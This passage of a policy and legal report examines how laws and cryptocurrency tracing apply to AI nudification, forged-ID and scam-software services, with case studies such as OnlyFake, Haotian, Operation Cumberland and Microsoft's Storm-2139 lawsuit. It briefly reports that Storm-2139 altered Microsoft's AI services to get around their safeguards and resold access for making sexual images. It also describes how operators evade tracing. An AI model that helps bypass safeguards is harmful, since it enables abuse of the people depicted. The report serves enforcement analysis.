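| EU | Providing the tool is banned, with fines | The ban probably exempts purely private use, and national criminal laws differ |
| US (federal) | The main statute covers publishing images, not supplying the tool | Publishing an image, or threatening to, is a crime |

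Since 29 June 2026, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence covers services, so it applies to websites. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the operator was supplying the tool for that use, so calling a nudification site a photo editor should not protect its operator.

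Operators have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation for Indicator, gives some reason to doubt that many could prove this. The investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The sites mainly relied on users to confirm that they had consent. The picture showed nobody real, so the test doesn't prove how the sites would treat a photograph taken without permission.

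The British offence expressly covers acts abroad by UK nationals and by bodies formed under UK law. It might therefore apply to the busy site that ISD found registered in both England and Belize, through the site's English company. An operator with no British connection would be harder to prosecute, because prosecutors would have to show that serving a customer in England amounted to supplying the tool there.

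The offence may matter more to payment companies than to foreign operators. British financial businesses must report when they suspect they are handling the proceeds of crime. A processor that knows what a nudification site sells now has a stronger reason to report it or stop serving it, even if nobody arrests the operator.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the ban covers systems intended to make CSAM or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible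 for the modified version.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. If the 85 sites in Lakatos's review split his highest estimate of $36 million a year equally, each would take in about $424,000. The maximum fine for each would then be about $30,000, which some operators could treat as a business cost.

National regulators enforce the ban. In Germany, the regulator is the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. Austria had not named an authority when the ban began, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026). These regulators can't arrest anyone, but EU market surveillance law lets them buy samples under a cover identity and ask businesses who owns a website. They could therefore make the kind of test purchase that police often use to start a trace.

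American federal law mainly covers what people do with an image after it is made. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult. A service that sends an image only to the customer who ordered it has probably not published it. Prosecutors may need to use state law or another federal offence, depending on how the service operates.

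Forged documents require less new law. US law already covers computer files and software made mainly for producing false identity documents, if the supplier knows or intends that somebody will use them that way. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to make, supply or possess articles for use in fraud, including programs and electronic data. A face-swapping program could fall under the same provisions, but many people use such programs lawfully, so a payment for one is much weaker evidence than a recording of the customer using it to deceive somebody.

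### Where paying is not a crime

In England and Wales, the main offence for customers of nudification services is creating, or requesting the creation of, an intimate image of an adult without consent. Parliament passed the offence in summer 2025, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force on 6 February 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's note, attributes the government's action to the controversy over sexualised images made with X's Grok chatbot.

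Under that definition, Adam commits the offence when he asks the service to undress a woman who has not agreed to it, not when he buys a $10 pack of credits. He might buy the credits and upload a photograph of himself, or never use them. The exchange's records would look the same in each case, so police would need the service's files or Adam's devices to show what he did. Koever reports that users can often make their first few images for free after giving an email address, so some offenders leave no payment to trace.

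The British nudification offence does not cover possessing the tool, although Osborne Clarke's guide says it does. A separate offence in the Act covers possessing tools made to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years, but it had not come into force by August 2026. A customer who buys and keeps such a tool could still break existing law by making images with it.

The European ban is even less likely to reach private customers. The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from its obligations. Police would therefore depend on national criminal law. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making a sexual deepfake and then releasing it publicly, but not making one and keeping it.

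Customers of AI-generated CSAM have much less room for a legal defense, although one point of American law is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession at home of obscene AI images that show no real child. Prosecutors appealed. The Supreme Court has long refused to extend that protection to obtaining obscene material from elsewhere, so the protection would help someone who makes images on his own computer more than someone who buys them.

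### Freezing money and closing markets

Stablecoin issuers can freeze coins without an arrest. The issuer disables the coins at an address and can later create the same number for the authorities or the victims, which OSCE lists among the ways to recover criminal money. AMLBot, a company that sells compliance checks, estimated that Tether froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025. This shows that freezing is routine, but it doesn't show that freezing works against small services. The Uzbek suspect had little USDT left when police found him, and an operator who cashes out every week would lose at most a week's income.

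The best time to freeze a nudification service's coins may be just before it pays its affiliates, when the money is in one place. The service would lose the money and perhaps also the affiliates, who bring in its customers.

Action against marketplaces has had short-lived effects when sellers could move elsewhere. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut Huione Group, a Cambodian company, off from American banks, and Telegram removed the marketplace linked to it. Sellers there had offered money laundering, stolen data and face-swapping software to scammers. *Wired* reported in June 2025 that a rival, Tudou Guarantee, was already handling about $15 million a day, compared with $16.4 million at the Huione marketplace before it closed. The figures came from Elliptic, which sells tracing, but they don't help the industry show that tracing stops crime.

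In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs because nobody owned them. That ruling would not protect a nudification company, which has owners and bank accounts.

Exchanges can close a customer's account under their own terms, without proving a crime. Coinbase could have done this to any of the 6,500 people it matched against the IWF's data. It's unclear how often customers whose accounts are closed stop buying rather than open an account elsewhere.

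### Domains, app stores and payment companies

Indicator investigators found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the day the EU ban began. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the one site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, so its EU connection may have given the operator more reason to comply. These first-day results are too early to judge the ban. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools.

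After authorities seize a domain, search results pointing to it can still harm victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament across 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes or similar material. For 26 members, they found search results pointing to domains that were no longer online, for example because authorities had seized them. They recommend that search engines remove all results for a domain after it is seized.

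Pressure on app stores has had mixed results. ISD could still easily find nudification apps in both stores in March 2026, two months after the Tech Transparency Project's investigation. By June, the apps no longer appeared for the same search terms. The companies may have needed repeated complaints before they acted effectively. ISD's later searches don't show whether the same developers had moved to websites or Telegram.

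Older research suggests that payment companies can be a more effective enforcement target than websites. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues studied spam advertising for medicines, counterfeit goods and software, and found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the products. Sellers could replace a domain cheaply, but replacing a bank took time and money. Like those sellers, nudification services recruit affiliates and use many domains. ISD found that a small number of linked operators run many of the nudification sites.

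The comparison is weaker now because sellers can also take cryptocurrency, as did most of the sites Gibson and colleagues examined. Losing card payments would still hurt sellers, since many customers presumably have a card but no cryptocurrency. The companies that take card payments and send cryptocurrency to the service are therefore probably the most useful targets, ahead of Visa and Mastercard, which may not know what the customer is buying.

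Shultz and colleagues want the EU to require payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They suggest liability for "failure to prevent" abuse, modelled on British law, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery or fraud by an employee or agent unless it had suitable procedures in place. A regulator could then act against a known payment company without first identifying the anonymous operator.

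Pressure from payment companies can also remove lawful material. In July 2025 the game store itch.io hid its adult games from search after a campaign against some of them led payment companies to put pressure on the store. Developers whose games broke no law lost sales and could not contest the decision in court beforehand. A narrow duty tied to specific offences would be less likely to affect lawful material than a general demand to avoid sexual content.

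### The privacy objection

Critics of tracing object that it gives the state a record of everybody's payments. The Fifth Circuit's comparison with bank records seems weakest against this objection. Police who subpoena a bank see only the accounts they asked about, but once they learn that an address belongs to Adam, they can see everything it has ever sent or received and watch its later payments without asking a court again. Those payments may reveal a donation to a political group or the cost of medical treatment, so the three facts in each ledger entry can together show a good deal about his life.

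Defenders reply that Adam chose to use a public ledger, that police still need a legal demand to connect his transactions to his name, and that people who want more privacy can avoid exchanges. The appeals judges also made the last point, though they admitted that dealing without an intermediary takes technical skill. But governments have prosecuted the developers of mixers, and the EU will restrict privacy coins at regulated businesses from 2027. Courts can't sensibly rely on people being able to pay privately if other parts of the state are making that harder.

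Another concern is that people may be suspected because of a payment alone. The subpoena to Coinbase covered every customer who had paid the cluster, so investigators needed no evidence against any of them individually. If the cluster contained a wrongly labelled address, the police also received innocent people's records.

Identifying someone is much less intrusive than searching their home, which requires a warrant. But the warrant is a poor safeguard if it rests on a payment to a service with lawful uses. Before a search, investigators could check whether the amount matches a price for abusive output, whether the customer paid repeatedly, and whether the service's records link the customer to an image. They could also delete the records of people they rule out.

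Tracing also harms people who use privacy tools lawfully. After Tippe and Deckers mixed coins they had bought legally, a checking service blacklisted one of their addresses. An exchange that automatically closes accounts linked to blacklisted addresses punishes customers who cannot know which rule they broke. Requiring human review, an explanation and an appeal would slow exchanges slightly, but it would let customers explain a lawful reason for mixing, such as hiding their salary from a shopkeeper.

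## What do the cases against AI services show so far?

Prosecutors have charged very few people with running an AI abuse service. The most complete case concerns OnlyFake, a site that sold forged identity documents. Its operator took cryptocurrency, sold to undercover FBI agents and withdrew his earnings through an exchange account in his own name. Those details are almost everything investigators need for an ordinary trace, but prosecutors have not said whether a trace identified him.

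Less is known about the other cases. Tracing companies have followed money to sellers of face-swapping software, but nobody seems to have charged those sellers. Police have arrested people over AI-generated sexual images but have said little about how customers paid.

### The OnlyFake case

Yurii Nazarenko began by forging passport scans by hand in Ukraine. A good one could take him a week (Cox, 2026, *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*), so he built a website that put customers' details into templates. He later added AI-generated faces and backgrounds.

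OnlyFake charged about $15 for an image of a fake identity document. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* that the site had produced at least 10,000 of these images between about 2021 and 2024. They included driving licences for all 50 US states and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and could buy packs of up to 1,000.

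The journalist Joseph Cox revealed the site's existence in February 2024, after using one of its forged British passports to pass the identity check at OKX, a large exchange. FBI agents bought five documents from the site that May and June. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a blogger's summary of the indictment, reports that a customer service worker told one agent how to get the forgeries past exchanges' checks. That advice makes it hard to believe the site's disclaimer that its documents were only for use "as a joke for friends".

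Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025. On 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud with identity documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Prosecutors dropped the other six charges, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report on the court papers by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. On 26 June a Manhattan judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

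The $1.2 million doesn't fit easily with the other figures. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in $150,000, or less after bulk discounts. To earn $1.2 million, the site would have had to sell 80,000 at full price, which is possible because 10,000 is only a minimum. *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* (Underhill, 2026) describes OnlyFake as subscription-based, so some customers may have paid for access they barely used. The government may also have valued the coins at a later, higher price, as it did with Dark Scandals. The announcement mentions only "hundreds of thousands of dollars" from customers.

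### What identified Nazarenko?

*Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Cox's interview, reports that Nazarenko cashed out through an exchange account in his own name. The FBI's purchases would have given agents at least one payment address. If coins from that address later reached his account, agents could have identified him through a legal demand to the exchange, much as investigators identified Jong Woo Son of Welcome to Video.

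Agents could plausibly have identified Nazarenko in other ways. He bought scans of real documents through Telegram, worked with a team and had competitors who attacked his site, so somebody may have informed on him. The company that hosted his site was another possible lead. Agents may have found the exchange account only when they were checking a name they already had. The announcement credits the FBI and thanks the Romanian authorities but doesn't mention tracing. Frank on Fraud's summary of the indictment describes the purchases but not a trace.

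Tracing may have been more useful for proving what Nazarenko earned. Cox's newsletter about the interview, *An AI Fraud Kingpin's Confessions*, reports that Nazarenko destroyed his laptop and emails after the first article about OnlyFake and got a new phone. In the Silk Road case, prosecutors could compare Ross Ulbricht's laptop with the market's servers. Prosecutors may have had no laptop to use against Nazarenko, but he could not destroy the blockchain or the exchange's records.

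The announcement mentions no charges against customers, although investigators knew about some of them. In February 2024 a United Nations panel of experts wrote to Nazarenko that North Korean IT workers had used his documents to get jobs under false names, and he refused its request for information. The panel seems to have learned about these workers from other evidence, since its letter already contained the allegation.

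Buyers could easily go elsewhere after OnlyFake. Frank on Fraud reports that Resistant AI, a company that sells document checks, found similar services with more templates and more traffic than OnlyFake ever had. Resistant AI benefits from concern about forgeries, but Cox also reports that OnlyFake had copycats and that the FBI shut down some competitors. Police closed one rival, VerifTools, in August 2025. US authorities linked about $6.4 million of proceeds to it, more than five times what Nazarenko forfeited, and Dutch police copied its servers. If the site kept order records, those copies could be a better source of customers' names than the payments.

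### When the name at the exchange is false

OnlyFake also matters because a trace usually ends with an exchange's identity records, and the site sold documents that could make those records false.

Suppose Adam opens an exchange account with a forged driving licence and uses it to pay a nudification service. Carl, a police officer, correctly traces the payment to the exchange and sends it a legal demand. He receives the name on the licence, which may belong to nobody. If Adam used a real person's details, Carl may start investigating someone who has never heard of the service. The accounts that AudiA6 used to launder money were more useful to police, because whoever had sold or lost the documents was at least a real person they could question.

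Carl would still have other leads. Adam had to fund the account, and if he used a bank card, the bank may know him from long before he bought the licence. The exchange should also have his phone number, email address and login locations. Investigators relied on records like these for the four Welcome to Video accounts that had no registered name.

Even 80,000 forged documents would be few compared with a large exchange's tens of millions of customers, so most traces should still reach a real name. False names are probably more common among suspects than among customers generally, because people who expect an investigation have more reason to buy a forgery. This is likely to affect cases against operators the most, since someone buying a $10 pack of fake nudes is unlikely to spend $15 on a forged passport first.

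Exchanges' responses can also help investigators. According to Antipov, former OKX employees said the exchange tightened its checks after Cox's test. The FBI's five purchases gave it examples of OnlyFake's work. If an exchange compared these with the pictures in its own files, it might find accounts that used the same templates or backgrounds. If police obtained the site's order records, they could ask exchanges to search for the names that customers had typed in. It isn't public whether the FBI has those records or has asked any exchange to do this.

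### Money traced to face-swapping software

Some businesses also ask customers to appear on camera, so a forged photograph alone isn't enough. Haotian, a face-swapping program that its sellers market to scammers, changes a person's appearance during a live call. In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter on a Microsoft Teams call saw his own face on another man, who could pinch his cheek or cover his nose without spoiling the effect. The call wasn't an identity check, so it doesn't show that Haotian would get someone past an exchange's camera test.

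Elliptic, which sells blockchain tracing services, traced at least $3.9 million in payments to four of Haotian's wallets. It linked almost half of the money to a marketplace under sanctions. This is the clearest published trace of an AI abuse service since the WormGPT study, and the amount is more than 100 times larger than the one in that study.

The trace shows that Haotian had substantial income and did much of its business on a marketplace that also served criminals. It doesn't show who bought the software or what they did with it. If buyers paid through the marketplace, the ledger may show only the marketplace's wallet as the payer, and the buyers' names would be in the marketplace's own records. The income total could also be far too low, because tracing tools sometimes find only a small part of a service's addresses.

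Nobody appears to have been charged with running Haotian. Prosecutors would need to connect the four wallets to a person, probably through an exchange or another business that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. They would also need to prove that the sellers knew or intended that customers would use the program for fraud. Marketing aimed at scammers would help prove this.

### Do scammers who buy AI earn more?

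Chainalysis, another tracing company, has looked for links between AI sellers and scams across many cases by labeling the addresses that belong to each and checking for payments between them. In early 2026 it reported that scam operations with such links took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for those without.

The scams that paid AI vendors may have been more than four times as profitable for reasons other than AI. A large operation can afford more software, so its use of AI may have been a result of its success. The method may also exaggerate the difference. The more of an operation's addresses Chainalysis has found, the more of its income it will see and the more likely it is to see a payment to an AI vendor.

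A few very large scams can also skew the averages, and Chainalysis has a commercial interest in showing that its data can reveal such connections. The figures are good evidence that some scammers buy from AI vendors, but weak evidence of how much the purchases help them.

Chainalysis has also reported that the income of AI vendors on the marketplace linked to Huione grew by 1,900%, or twentyfold, between 2021 and 2024. The marketplace was new in 2021, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from new demand for AI and how much from sellers moving to a growing market.

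### Scam software traced through company records

For *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates security threats, and the Associated Press interviewed scammers in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines, where many workers are victims of trafficking. They learned which software the scammers used, and C4ADS then examined the programs' code, domain registrations, company records and Telegram channels.

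One product, KT Smart Translation, let scammers write to their targets in more than 100 languages. It also had a role-playing chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that customers could supply with knowledge of a particular industry. The other, a set of 13 tools called 007TG, could manage conversations across many social media accounts. One tool monitored employees' screens, which Di Girolamo thinks helped bosses control trafficked workers.

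Customers could pay for KT in cryptocurrency on Tron. C4ADS investigated KT and another product, 007TG, using company and technical records rather than tracing payments. It concluded that a Singapore company probably operated 007TG, but it found no registered company that matched the description given for KT. Payments could therefore be one of the better remaining leads to KT's owners, if investigators can find its payment address.

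The software also has lawful uses. Both sellers presented their products as help for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and an honest exporter might want a translation tool. C4ADS states that naming a company in its study doesn't imply the company broke the law, and it reports no charges against the people behind either product.

007TG shut down in December 2025, saying that hackers had damaged its systems. Around the same time, trading stopped in the Telegram groups of Tudou Guarantee, the marketplace that had taken over much of Huione's business, but C4ADS found no direct link between the two events. The websites and Telegram channels also disappeared, though C4ADS could use archived copies.

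### Arrests over AI-generated abuse images

Operation Cumberland is the largest known police action against customers of an AI abuse service. In November 2024, Danish police arrested the main suspect, who allegedly made CSAM with AI and distributed it through a platform he ran. Customers made what Europol called a symbolic online payment to get a password. By the time Europol announced the operation in February 2025, police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 and searched 33 homes.

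Europol did not say whether customers had paid in cryptocurrency or how police identified them. If they paid by card or through a payment app, police could have asked the payment company for their names without blockchain tracing. Logins on the platform could also have identified many of them. The case shows that police can identify customers of an AI service even when they paid only a small amount, but it isn't evidence that blockchain tracing helps.

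Europol called the case exceptionally challenging because some countries had no law against this kind of material. Police may therefore have identified some customers they could not charge, which may be one reason they had arrested only 9% of the identified suspects by the time of the announcement. Another is that investigations take time, and Europol expected more arrests.

### A company that sued its abusers

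Microsoft filed a civil lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Its members had collected stolen login details for Microsoft's AI services, altered the services to get around their safeguards, and sold access. Customers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let the company seize a website the group relied on. According to Microsoft, members began speculating online about who had been identified, and some wrote to its lawyers to blame each other. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

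Microsoft said that the sellers offered different levels of service at different prices, but it did not say how customers paid. Because the images were made on its own systems, Microsoft could look at which stolen accounts were in use, when, and from where, which police usually can't do. An operator who runs an open model on his own computers would leave no such records, so this approach works only against services that depend on a model hosted by somebody else. A civil suit also can't put anyone in prison, though Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

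### Seized deepfake sites

In June 2026, the US Justice Department seized CFake and SOCFake, two sites that published fake sexual images of famous women. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that prosecutors described it as the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Italian police had told US authorities about the site and shared evidence with France. French police arrested a man in Nice on 10 June and accuse him of being one of CFake's administrators.

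French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos, showing 14,000 people. CFake also had 200,000 user accounts. TechSpot doesn't mention payments, and it's unclear whether the sites charged anyone. The sites published images, while a nudification service makes them to order, so the case offers little guidance on finding an anonymous customer. The accounts may still help identify customers if police can show that some users uploaded images they had bought elsewhere.

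The two sites published deepfakes openly, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act applied to them directly. The Act would be harder to use against a nudification service that sends images only to its customers, even if police could trace every payment.

### Payment accounts as evidence

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography*, an investigation by a group that specialises in public records, shows that payment accounts can help link services without blockchain tracing. In 2024 the group examined four popular nudification sites that seemed separate. It found similar designs, overlapping company names and a server that hosted 35 related domains. Two of the sites also sent customers paying in cryptocurrency to the same Coinbase account.

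The sites' shared Coinbase account is strong evidence of a common business, because somebody had to decide where each site's money went. Coinbase also checks its customers' identities, so its records might have named the person who opened the account. Police could have obtained those records with a single legal demand, which would have been much faster than clustering thousands of addresses first.

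The network took payment in more than a dozen ways and changed them often. It disguised some sales as purchases of video game items. One seller account on a games marketplace made around 200 sales in a week. None of those sales would appear on a blockchain as a payment to a nudification site, although the marketplace would have records of them.

Bellingcat also looked up the companies behind two seller accounts on another games marketplace, G2A. One account listed a company run by a businessman in Spain, and the other listed a company in which he owned 96 of the 100 shares. He did not reply to Bellingcat's questions. The records suggest the two accounts were connected, but don't prove that he ran the sites or knew what every sale was for.

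When Bellingcat contacted the payment companies, several closed the accounts. G2A suspended its sellers and said it would report them to the authorities. This stopped some sales, at least temporarily, but it also warned the operators. If police had wanted to follow the payments or make a test purchase, they would have needed the accounts to stay open longer. Payment companies could avoid this by reporting accounts to police first and agreeing on when to close them, but each day of delay would allow more abuse.

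### Five conditions for a successful trace

A trace can support a case only if customers pay in a coin that investigators can follow and investigators know an address that belongs to the service. The money must then lead to a business that checks identity and answers a legal demand. The person it names must have committed an offence under the law where they live, or under the law of a place that can extradite or prosecute them.

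All five conditions have to hold in the same case. If each held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they aren't independent. An operator careful enough to use a privacy coin is probably careful about exchanges too, while a careless one may make several mistakes.

The table applies the conditions to each case, using what authorities, companies and investigators have published. "Not public" means nobody has disclosed the answer, though police may know it. OnlyFake has two rows, one for its operator, who left an account in his own name, and one for its customers, who had access to forged documents.

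| Case | Traceable coin | Known service address | Path to a business that checks identity | Business that answers | Offence where the person lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlyFake, operator | Yes, customers could pay in bitcoin | Probably, from the FBI's purchases | Yes, an exchange account in his own name | Not public | Apparently in Romania, which extradited him |
| OnlyFake, customers | Yes | Probably | Weak, since their documents may be forged | Not public | Usually, if they used a forgery to deceive |
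| Haotian, operators | Yes | Yes, four wallets | Not public | Not public | Depends on proving that they sold it for fraud |
| 007TG and KT, operators | Yes for KT, on Tron | Not public | Not public | Not public | Depends on proving that they sold it for crime |
| Operation Cumberland, customers | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | In some countries only |
| Storm-2139, operators | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Probably, since they used stolen logins |
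| CFake and SOCFake, operators | No payments reported | No payments reported | No payments reported | No payments reported | Apparently in France, where police arrested one suspect |
| Four linked nudification sites, operators | Yes, as one of many options | Yes, a payment account shared by two sites | Yes, Coinbase | Several companies closed accounts, and G2A promised to tell the authorities | Varies by country |
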